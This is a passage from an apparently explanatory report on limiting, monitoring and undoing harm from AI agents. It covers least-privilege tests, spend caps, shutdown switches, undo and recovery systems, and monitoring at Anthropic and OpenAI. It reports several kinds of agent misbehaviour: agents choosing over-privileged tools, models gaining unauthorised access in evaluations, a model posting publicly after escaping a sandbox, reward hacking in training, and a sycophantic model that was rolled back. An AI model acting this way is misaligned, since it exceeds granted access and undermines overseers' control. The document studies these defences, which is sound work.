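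Agents often take more access than they need when given the choice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where a tool with limited access was enough. Most of the models sometimes picked a more powerful tool anyway, although the more restrained ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so less than 10% of the time. Models picked more powerful tools more often after a tool had failed. This is a problem because the failure may be the result of another control working as intended.

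Labelling tools and training models both reduce agents' use of unnecessary access. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling each tool with its level of access helped every model that had measurably chosen powerful tools too early to do so less often. Irrelevant labels in the same format did not have this effect. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to stay within the access that each task required, and the rate at which it exceeded that access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They still conclude that training does not replace permission checks and sandboxes. Labels and training affect what an agent tends to do, but those tendencies matter much less if the agent has no credential for the tool.

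Least privilege can't prevent misuse of access that the job requires. A refund agent must be able to issue refunds, so it can also issue wrongful ones.

A short-lived credential limits how long access lasts. Cowork keeps the user's main credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a single-session token with narrower rights. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own access. If a refund token expired after ten minutes, a thief who copied it and issued one refund a minute could issue at most ten. But if the agent's software renews the token automatically, the agent keeps its access even though the thief's copy expires.

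Approvals need similar limits because an agent could reuse an old one. The controls in Jing's system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and they blocked every attempt after Jing made each approval valid for only one use.

### Spending and rate caps

Many services offer a spending alert and a spending limit on the same settings page, but only the limit contains the damage. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spend alerts notify a customer when spending reaches a chosen threshold, but requests continue. If the customer turns on the separate hard limit, requests fail once tracked spending reaches it. Anthropic also rejects requests after a customer reaches a limit it has set.

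Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company repeatedly tried to fix a corrupted record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. No attacker was involved. At that average rate, a $500 spending cap would have stopped the calls after about 36 seconds.

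The period of a cap matters as much as its size. A monthly cap of $10,000 would have let the same agent spend the whole month's budget in about 12 minutes. An hourly cap stops spending sooner, but it resets each hour, so losses accumulate until someone responds. The $1,000 hourly cap on refunds from the earlier loss calculation would permit $24,000 of wrongful refunds in a day.

A spending cap also limits only the spending it counts. The provider's limit counts the cost of running the model, so the refunds that the agent pays out need a separate cap. The accounting agent ran up a bill and also disrupted live business transactions, and a spending cap would have reduced that disruption only by ending the episode sooner. Some of the worst actions, such as publishing a patient's records, may cost a fraction of a cent, so a spending cap may not stop them.

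### Staged release

A developer can also release a system to a few users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong, which limits how many people encounter a fault before anyone discovers it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, rolled out its sandbox gradually to check that the sandbox would not disrupt users' work. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to ship, and said it expected wider release of similarly capable models as defenders strengthened critical systems.

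Developers can also stage training. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was holding back its largest planned training run of one kind while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. This approach relies on small runs revealing the problems of large ones, which is doubtful for behaviour that appears only in more capable models.

Early stages are also unlikely to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of showing it even once. The developer would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. Someone would still have to notice the fault when it occurred, so staging works best for faults that are common and obvious.

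### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs that use its models. The software that runs the model uses each job's identifier to check with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the job receives no further model output. OpenAI says a stop takes effect within 35 seconds. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* attributes the delay to stored authorisations, which OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests. Control Room fails closed, so model output also stops if Control Room goes down.

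The design does not depend on the job obeying an order. This matches guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reported in Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job may keep running without the model. Ordinary code that the agent has already started could therefore continue.

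The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, and most of the response time comes before that. Under the targets OpenAI published in August 2026, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the shutdown would account for about 1% of the hour. In September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, staff stopped one run by hand about two and a half hours after an alert. Control Room would have shortened that delay only if a person or the monitoring system had given the order sooner.

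Shutting down the agent also doesn't recall what it has already sent. Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction that another system has received, which may go through after the agent stops. The business has to check each such instruction separately.

In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* argues that a shutdown could disrupt essential services that depend on the model, and that it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer should have the authority to order it. Narrower switches reduce both problems. For example, if each agent has its own identity, a company can revoke one agent's access and leave the others running.

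An untested switch may not work when someone needs it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to their tools. It says the drills should include teams of agents, since others may continue an agent's task after it is stopped.

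### Whether limits make agents less useful

The main objection to containment is that an agent with less access can do less work. Jing's sandbox blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11%), although the gate in front of it blocked none. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland (2026) report that even basic steps in building or testing software can need unexpected permissions, so a simple sandbox would often break Cursor's agents. OpenAI says that meeting stricter security standards for its research, including stronger isolation, has brought "great cost and delays".

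Some of these losses come from poor configuration. Jing traced all six refusals to a mismatch between the folders the gate allowed and those the sandbox allowed. Cursor's agents at first kept retrying commands the sandbox had blocked, but recovered much better once the software showed them which restriction was responsible. The sandboxes themselves use little memory or time. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that each of its sandboxes used at most about 200 megabytes of memory, and that running code in them took about 2% of total time.

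Limits can also make an agent more useful, because a user who knows that the agent can't reach anything important has less reason to approve every step. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. Cursor found that agents in its sandbox stopped 40% less often than those outside it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, argues that a boundary also simplifies the agent's task by removing irrelevant material, but it does not measure this effect.

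Both companies sell the products they measured, and neither figure measures harm. Cursor's comparison may also reflect differences in the work people run inside and outside the sandbox. But the approval requests that a sandbox removes probably provided little protection, since the testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused dangerous commands. Replacing those requests with a fixed boundary could improve both safety and speed, if whatever the user most needs to protect stays outside the boundary.

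It is less clear that people will read the remaining requests more carefully. Those requests deserve more attention because they ask for permission to leave the sandbox. But in the earlier experiment with simulated assistants, asking people less often did not make them more careful. Anthropic's original design for Cowork avoided the problem because no component could grant the code an exception.

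How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. A refund agent needs an order database, a payment tool and a way to write to customers, so the shop can block everything else with almost no loss of usefulness. A research assistant that has to follow links to unfamiliar websites can't work from a short list of addresses. It would make more sense to leave its network access fairly open and block access to private files and payment credentials.

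## Experiments with undoing harm

Containment limits harm but doesn't eliminate it. In the smaller shop, the hourly cap still let $3,000 of wrongful refunds go out. Recovery controls deal with the harm that remains. They do four jobs, and each needs preparation before anything goes wrong.

| Job | Example in the refund shop | Needed beforehand | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a saved state | Putting back customer records that the agent overwrote | A complete earlier copy, and permission to write it back | Anything people did because of the wrong records |
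| Running a compensating action | Charging a card to reverse a wrongful refund | Details of the refund, and a way to charge the card | Fees, delay and money already spent |
| Repairing a memory or model | Deleting a false rule that the agent stored about returns | An earlier version, and a record of which decisions used the rule | Decisions already made |
| Redress | Paying a customer's overdraft fee after a mistaken charge | A way to find the customer, and someone with authority to pay | Harm that money can't repair |

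### Snapshots, logs and compensating actions

A snapshot is a copy of data taken before a change. Suppose the refund agent is about to correct the addresses on 500 orders. The software copies the 500 records and lets the agent start only after confirming that the copy is complete. If the corrections turn out to be wrong, the software restores the old records.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever undoes the change must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. For example, if a courier has already delivered a parcel to a wrong address, restoring the record won't bring the parcel back.

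Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a software agent edit text files, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A method that removes only the agent's changes kept the later edit in the four cases where it was in a different paragraph. In the other four, where both edits affected the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added afterwards. This returned the database to its starting state, so a check against that state would have passed despite the lost row.

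Software can use an action log to determine what to reverse. In *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a design for agent systems, each entry has an identifier, a time, a source, a destination and a status showing whether the action finished. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching one task identifier to everything an agent does in every system it touches. An operator could then reverse one agent's task without undoing what other agents were doing at the same time.

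The shop can't restore a snapshot of a customer's bank account, because it doesn't control the bank's records. Instead, it has to offset the old action with a new one, called a compensating action. For a task with several steps, software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) credits this method to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. If the agent opened a return and then issued a refund against it, the software would reverse the refund first and then cancel the return. If it canceled the return first, the payment tool might reject the refund reversal because the return no longer exists.

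A compensating action can do harm if its confirmation gets lost. Suppose a payment provider charges a customer $40, but the connection drops. The agent sees an error and charges another $40. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure on 12 tasks, mainly with two small open models. The agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried the action duplicated its effect in 53% of trials.

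One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. With keys, success on a wire transfer task rose from 65% to 100%. But in five tasks the service had no protection against duplicate requests, and retrying produced a duplicate every time, with or without a key. The shop should find out whether its payment provider supports these keys before it relies on automatic reversals.

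### Which actions can be undone

Actions fall roughly into three classes:

- **Reversible:** The agent edits a private file, and the software has kept the earlier version.
- **Reversible at a cost or within a time limit:** The agent issues a refund, which the shop can reverse while the money is still in the account, or places an order, which it can cancel before dispatch.
- **Irreversible:** The agent discloses a secret, sends a message that someone reads, or injures a person.

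Waghmare and Sufi use a finer, five-level scale and applied it to 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools that change something, they label 115 irreversible and 49 either restorable or open to compensation at a known cost. The other 39 are hard to recover from, for example because a person has to step in. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools, also with AI assistance, the ratings matched the labels for 75. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, the reviewer rated the tool as harder to undo.

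A tool's name often doesn't show which class it belongs to. Closing a browser tab, for example, was reversible only for some combinations of browser and web page. In tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

Irreversible actions need controls that act beforehand because nothing done later can fully undo the harm. Some disclosures are easier to remedy than others. A company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but a patient can't change a leaked diagnosis.

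*Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agents, calls for human approval of irreversible actions that affect outside systems. But people often approve dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, so approval alone is weak protection. Where possible, it is better to make the action reversible. For example, an email program can hold each message for ten minutes, and a storage system can move files to a backup instead of deleting them.

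Before acting, software can also check whether the action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) criticizes earlier undo systems for agents because they let people inspect the rollback only after the action. Its system works out the steps to reverse an action in advance and refuses actions that it rates as too hard to reverse.

### Steering away from an accident

A refund agent can usually stop acting safely, because the shop can pay the refund later, but an agent driving a car towards an obstacle at speed cannot. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. The "recovery" in the title is from a dangerous situation, before any collision, so ReGuard is a preventive control by the definitions used here.

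The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines within limits. It considers how close the car would come to an obstacle if it steered as safely as possible from its current position onwards. If even the safest route ends in a collision, a crash is unavoidable. ReGuard estimates this closest distance for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate shows that the car could still avoid a crash afterwards, ReGuard allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the largest estimated distance. It learns to make these estimates by trial and error in a simulator, where it can crash as often as necessary.

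In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles. At each step, a language model read a description of the scene and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. ReGuard, a small language model, first drove the car alone. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a controller that had exact information about the scene.

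Pandya and colleagues then tested ReGuard on three other models and compared it with a classifier that could only respond by stopping. With all three models, ReGuard got the car safely to the goal most often. The classifier had the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, which can't happen with a real car. The car reached the goal no more often with the classifier than with no guardrail.

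Giving the stopping filter a separate steering policy did not help much. The filter had learned only whether the next move would cause a crash, so it often intervened too late for any steering to work. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, recognising only 56% of the actions from which its own steering could not save the car.

The method needs a simulator that accurately detects harm, which is easier to build for driving than for, say, privacy breaches. In a shopping test that required removing items from a cart to stay within $50, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well without special training.

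### From GoEX to STRATUS

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for letting users undo an agent's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Their software therefore lets the agent act, shows the user the result and offers to reverse it. When an action can't be reversed, such as sending an email, the software limits which services the agent can use.

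GoEX can undo actions in two ways. The first is versioning, which uses Git to track changes to files, or keeps a database change provisional until the user accepts it. This guarantees that the change can be undone, but other users may have to wait while a database change is provisional. The second is to have a language model write a reversing command, which GoEX can test on a small copy before the user relies on it. Other users don't have to wait, but the command may be wrong. Patil and colleagues don't report how often either method works.

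Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured what undo contributes. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair failures in cloud computing systems, where a bad repair can make an outage worse. It works in four steps:

1. It records the current state of the system.
2. It runs a repair of at most 20 commands, adding each change to a stack.
3. It scores the severity of the problem from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
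4. If the score has risen, it takes the changes off the stack, latest first, and reverses each one.

The agents in STRATUS can use only commands that have a corresponding undo. Only one agent can change the system at a time, so a rollback can't erase another agent's work. When a repair fails, STRATUS returns to the starting state and tries a different one, up to nine times.

Chen and colleagues tested three versions, all running on GPT-4o, on 13 repair problems:

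| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying without undo barely helped, because each attempt started with the damage left by the previous one. Undo also made retrying faster and slightly cheaper. Thirteen problems are too few to show the exact size of the benefit, and undo can't solve a problem if the agent never finds the right repair. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, STRATUS solved only three problems and took about an hour on each.

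On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved half, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But it solved eight of them by restarting parts of the system. This worked because the artificial faults disappeared on restart, whereas a real misconfiguration would have come back.

STRATUS guarantees that severity is no higher than it began once a repair has finished or been undone, but severity can rise before then. In an example from the paper, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The undo does nothing for customers whose requests failed in the meantime. The guarantee also assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues concede is difficult when a system interacts with the outside world.

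### Agents repairing their own mistakes

STRATUS reverses changes mechanically, but an agent that has to notice and repair its own mistake usually fails. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in customer service, office and everyday computing tasks. They recreated the situation as it was just after each mistake and let 12 models continue from there. A recovery counted as complete only if the agent fixed the mistake, left other data intact and finished the task. If there was a user to talk to, the agent also had to say what had gone wrong.

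The best model completed 16% of recoveries without help, and 27% when given an explanation of the mistake and guidance on repairing it. These figures include mistakes that were impossible to repair. Of the 129 mistakes, Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 had one. Twelve of the mistakes with a known fix were never corrected by any model.

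In one group of tasks, telling an agent that it had made a mistake, or where the mistake was, made almost no difference. Guidance on how to repair the mistake raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 attempts. A detective control that reports only that something went wrong may therefore do little to help an agent recover.

Finishing the task is also poor evidence of recovery. In another group, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test still contained the original mistake, which in some cases was a duplicate payment.

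Some attempts at recovery cause new harm. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code crashed partway through a task, after some of its changes had taken effect. Of 143 such cases, mostly in a simulated shopping application, 30 led to a harmful recovery. In 20 of these, the agent repeated something it had already done. In four it destroyed existing data, for example by emptying the user's shopping cart, and in six it did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. The harm remained at the end of all 30 runs. Most of the models were older, so current agents may do better.

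Idempotency keys would not have prevented all of this. In a small pilot, an agent that had to label its own actions gave a repeated action a new label, so the label could not be used to identify the repeat. Software could instead recognise repeats by their content. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, but it would also have matched legitimate repeats in 30 cases.

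An agent may also have to choose between several ways of repairing the same harm. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare recovery plans. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans, although they often disagreed. The researchers trained a small model on these judgements to choose between ten plans for each of 50 harmful situations. People preferred the resulting recovery to the unaided agent's about 67% of the time.

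That figure measures preference, and a preferred recovery can still be incomplete. In one scenario, an agent has posted confidential staff data in a public channel. It deletes the message, checks who still has access and tells the people concerned. These steps are sensible, but they can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read the data.

### Repairing a memory or a model

Many agents keep notes between sessions. If an attacker plants a note in a shop's agent saying that refunds no longer require a return, deleting the note prevents further mistakes but doesn't reverse the refunds the agent has already approved. To find those refunds, the shop needs the agent to have recorded, at the time of each decision, which notes it relied on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that most systems lack this record and that especially few can undo outside effects such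 as payments.

Erasing too much of an agent's memory causes a different problem, because an agent that no longer remembers issuing a refund may issue it again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always restore an agent's context to an earlier point but can only partly restore the outside world. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps a separate memory of what earlier attempts revealed.

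To undo a change in an agent's behaviour, restoring a saved copy works better than trying to reverse the change. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested both methods on an agent's prompt. Restoring the saved prompt brought back the old behaviour, but new prompts written to undo the change did not. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods were tested on different tasks and the three rewritten prompts were very similar. The tests also show why an average score is a poor check. In one comparison, 20 tasks went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average hardly moved although about one task in six had a different outcome.

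OpenAI restored a saved version of an entire model in April 2025. By its own account, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy. The next day it began switching back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the restoration.

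OpenAI was able to roll back the model because it still had the old version, but the rollback could not undo the previous days' conversations or anything users had done because of them. OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. If someone had stopped taking medication after the model praised the idea, restoring the old model would not have helped unless that person asked again.

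Redress starts with finding out who was harmed and telling them. This is much easier for a shop with a list of refunds than for a company with hundreds of millions of users and no record of what they did next. Researchers have barely tested redress in experiments. SecondChance requires agents to admit their mistakes to users, and participants in Li and colleagues' study valued clear communication, but neither project tested compensation.

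### Whether undo encourages risk

People who know that they can undo a mistake may take less care to avoid it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recovery tools could weaken the incentive to invest in prevention, but they did not test this, and neither did the experiments with GoEX, STRATUS or SecondChance. No one appears to have published a direct test, which would give people or agents the same tasks with and without an undo feature and count their risky actions.

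The evidence is clearer that designers relax other controls when actions can be undone. GoEX was designed partly so that people could review actions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand. Claude Code's auto mode does not check edits to project files because users can review them later.

Waghmare and Sufi used recorded agent sessions to calculate the effect of dropping the approval requirement whenever a copy of the file was saved. This would have removed 15 approval requests, 14 of them in sessions where someone had planted malicious instructions. All 15 files could be restored exactly in a simulation, so replacing approval with a saved copy might be worthwhile, but it would have removed human review mostly during attacks.

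Undo can still be worthwhile even if it makes people or agents somewhat more reckless. If the shop recovers 60% of every loss, wrongful refunds would have to rise to two and a half times their previous level before it was worse off. Irreversible harm leaves no such margin, so an agent that becomes careless because it can undo most of its actions is most dangerous when it takes one it can't undo.

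## Records of monitoring and warning in systems in use

People can't undo a mistake until they know about it, so recovery depends on detective controls. A detective control reduces harm only if software records an event, a detector flags it as suspicious, the system alerts someone, and that person understands the alert and acts on it. If any step after the recording fails, the operator has a log of the harm but is not protected from it.

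| Step | In the refund shop | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The payment tool logs each refund | Store credit goes out through a tool that keeps no log |
| Judge | A monitor flags a card with nine refunds in a week | A fraudster uses nine cards |
| Send | The monitor emails the night shift | The address belongs to someone who has left |
| Understand | The clerk sees why nine refunds are odd | The alert gives only a card number and a score |
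| Act | The clerk blocks the card | The clerk has no authority to block it before morning |

A better detector fixes only the second of these steps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports trouble at several of the others. Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents, but the monitoring had not covered evaluations, the tests that it and outside companies run on its models. For most evaluations, it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

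In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to SecurityWeek, the search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch. Anthropic found that batch in August and, on scanning it, identified a fourth case from January, so the evidence had been in the logs for at least six months.

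The later steps failed in Anthropic's checks on training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers can easily make this mistake when harm is rare and most flags are wrong. By spring 2026 Anthropic was also producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Those environments returned to use only after they were fixed and passed a new review, so for them the freeze turned a detective control into a preventive one.

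### Rules, classifiers and models that read transcripts

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent on Monday that a lamp never arrived, and on Tuesday that it arrived broken. A rule that flags any order refunded for more than its price won't catch this, because the refund matches the price. A classifier that scores one message at a time may pass both, since each is plausible on its own. A language model that reads the whole conversation can detect that the two stories conflict.

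The rule still has advantages. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time, and catches every case it covers, provided the records are right. A classifier can recognise wording that no rule covers, but staff may struggle to explain its score. A model that reads transcripts can output reasons for an alert, which helps the person who receives it, but the model is slower and costs more. An attacker may also have written some of the text it reads, and Zhou and colleagues showed that such text can stall a guardrail that reasons at length.

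A monitor needs to know what the task allowed, even if it reads everything. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and to give the monitor a statement of what is in scope. Anthropic accepts either a rule-based monitor or a model.

### Checks during a task and checks afterwards

In response to the July findings, Anthropic added a classifier that runs during evaluations. When a model tries to get out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It supplements sampled reviews, which took place after the task had ended, too late to do any of these things.

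Sampling makes rare events easy to miss. If the three cases that Anthropic first found had each appeared in a single, separate transcript, a reviewer who read a random tenth of the 141,000 transcripts would have had a 27% chance of seeing at least one of them.

Later reviews are still useful. The reviewer knows how the task ended, can take time over a doubtful case, and doesn't interrupt anyone's work with a false alarm. Stored transcripts also let a company search for a problem it did not know about at the time, which is how Anthropic found all four cases.

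Fast detection matters most when damage accumulates. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic went back to a saved version of the model and lost three days of training. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had not detected similar behaviour until late in training, when going back would presumably have meant losing far more training.

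Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a live monitor lowers the score of every training run in which it catches misbehaviour, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to behave well. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training environments to avoid rewarding evasion.

### Monitoring a long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first gave its own staff limited, monitored access and saw behaviour that its earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, a sandbox failed after about an hour, and the model posted material on a public site. OpenAI says it quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the approach in their own work. In another case, a control that judged actions one at a time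 failed because, according to OpenAI, each step of a long task can look acceptable even when the full sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring access, it built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model had done in a session. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as the model takes them. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting round a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

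The pause makes this a containment control as well as a detective one, because it limits what the model can do next but does not undo its earlier actions. Sending the warning to the user is a possible weak point, since the user knows better than anyone what the task was meant to achieve but also wants it finished. In the approval experiments, people in that position allowed many dangerous actions. OpenAI does not report how often users resumed a paused session, or how often they were right to.

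To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay and the test included only problems that someone had already discovered.

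OpenAI also says it observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The model may have stopped doing it, or the monitor may have missed it. During those weeks, OpenAI was adjusting the monitor, which it had deliberately made cautious at first, to interrupt users less. It says this didn't weaken the safeguards. Comparing the monitor's miss rates before and after the adjustment would test that claim.

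### What a count of alerts leaves out

A company with a full record of alerts can report how much activity it monitors, how quickly alerts arrive and how many were serious, and still not know how many harmful events went unnoticed. Fewer alerts may mean that the agents behave better, that the monitor has become less sensitive, or that the agents now do more of their work unmonitored.

Comparing two independent sources can give an estimate of the missing number, as when ecologists estimate a fish population by marking and recapturing fish. Suppose the refund shop's monitor finds 20 wrongful refunds in a month, an auditor separately finds 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The monitor caught half of the auditor's cases, so it probably caught about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 40. Together the two found 25, so about 15 went unnoticed. The estimate will be too low if the monitor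 and the auditor tend to find the same easy cases, which is another example of common-cause failure.

To try this, a developer would need several separate channels, and would have to record which channel found each event first and whether the others would have found it too. Anthropic had some of these channels by February 2026, when its risk report listed informal observation by staff, automated review of coding sessions, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users.

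Outsiders can also look for what a company's own monitors miss. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal models and private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. This is a judgement about what the agents could have done, and it doesn't provide a miss rate for the monitors. METR acknowledges that companies could withdraw without public notice and have private information removed, and that it held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

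### Warnings and automatic braking in cars

Carmakers have sold both an advisory and a preventive control for the same kind of crash, which allows a more direct comparison of the two functions. Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes, usually after a warning.

*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 US states. Later studies had far more data. The largest are *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) and *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), both from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020*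 (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared the systems within one company's cars. The table shows how much less often equipped cars ran into the vehicle ahead.

| Study | Warning alone | With automatic braking | Injury crashes, warning alone | Injury crashes, with braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, crashes in 2010–2014 | 27% | 50% | 20% | 56% |
| PARTS, 2015–2020 models | 16% | 49% | 19% | 53% |
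| Leslie and colleagues, 2013–2020 GM models | 20% | 40–45% | 25% | 55–58% |
| PARTS, 2015–2023 models | Not analysed | 49% | Not analysed | Not analysed |

PARTS stopped analyzing warnings separately because few newer cars have a warning without automatic braking. More recent figures for automatic braking are similar to the earlier ones. NHTSA's overview page, *PARTS*, reports a 55% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries, and the University of Michigan's transport research institute found a 57% reduction in injury crashes among newer GM cars (UMTRI, 2026).

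Cicchino also included a Volvo system that braked without first alerting the driver and worked only at up to 19 miles per hour. It reduced rear-end crashes by 43%, well above the figure for warnings. A warning by itself is still worth having, as USDOT's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) links it to 22% fewer crashes among large trucks.

None of these studies assigned cars to drivers at random, so the results depend on how the researchers matched the cars. Cicchino mostly compared cars that had an optional system with cars of the same model that did not, and adjusted for factors such as where the owner kept the car and who drove it. The Volvo system came as standard, so researchers had to compare those cars with similar models from other makers. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) acknowledges that nearly all the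 cars with optional systems also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead and may account for some of the reduction. The first version of the study estimated reductions of 23% and 39%. The estimates rose to 27% and 50% after another carmaker supplied information and some states supplied another year of crash data.

PARTS used a different method because it didn't know how far people had driven each car. It compared how often cars struck another vehicle with how often they were hit from behind, assuming that a car's own forward braking doesn't affect how often it is hit. In the 2025 data, cars with automatic braking struck another vehicle 115,248 times and were hit 364,432 times, or about 32 strikes for every 100 hits received. Cars without it struck another vehicle 467,649 times and were hit 618,350 times, or about 76 strikes for every 100 hits. The rate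 was therefore 58% lower for cars with automatic braking. PARTS then adjusted for the driver, the weather, the road and the car, including a correction for the newest models, nearly all of which have automatic braking. This lowered the estimate to 49%.

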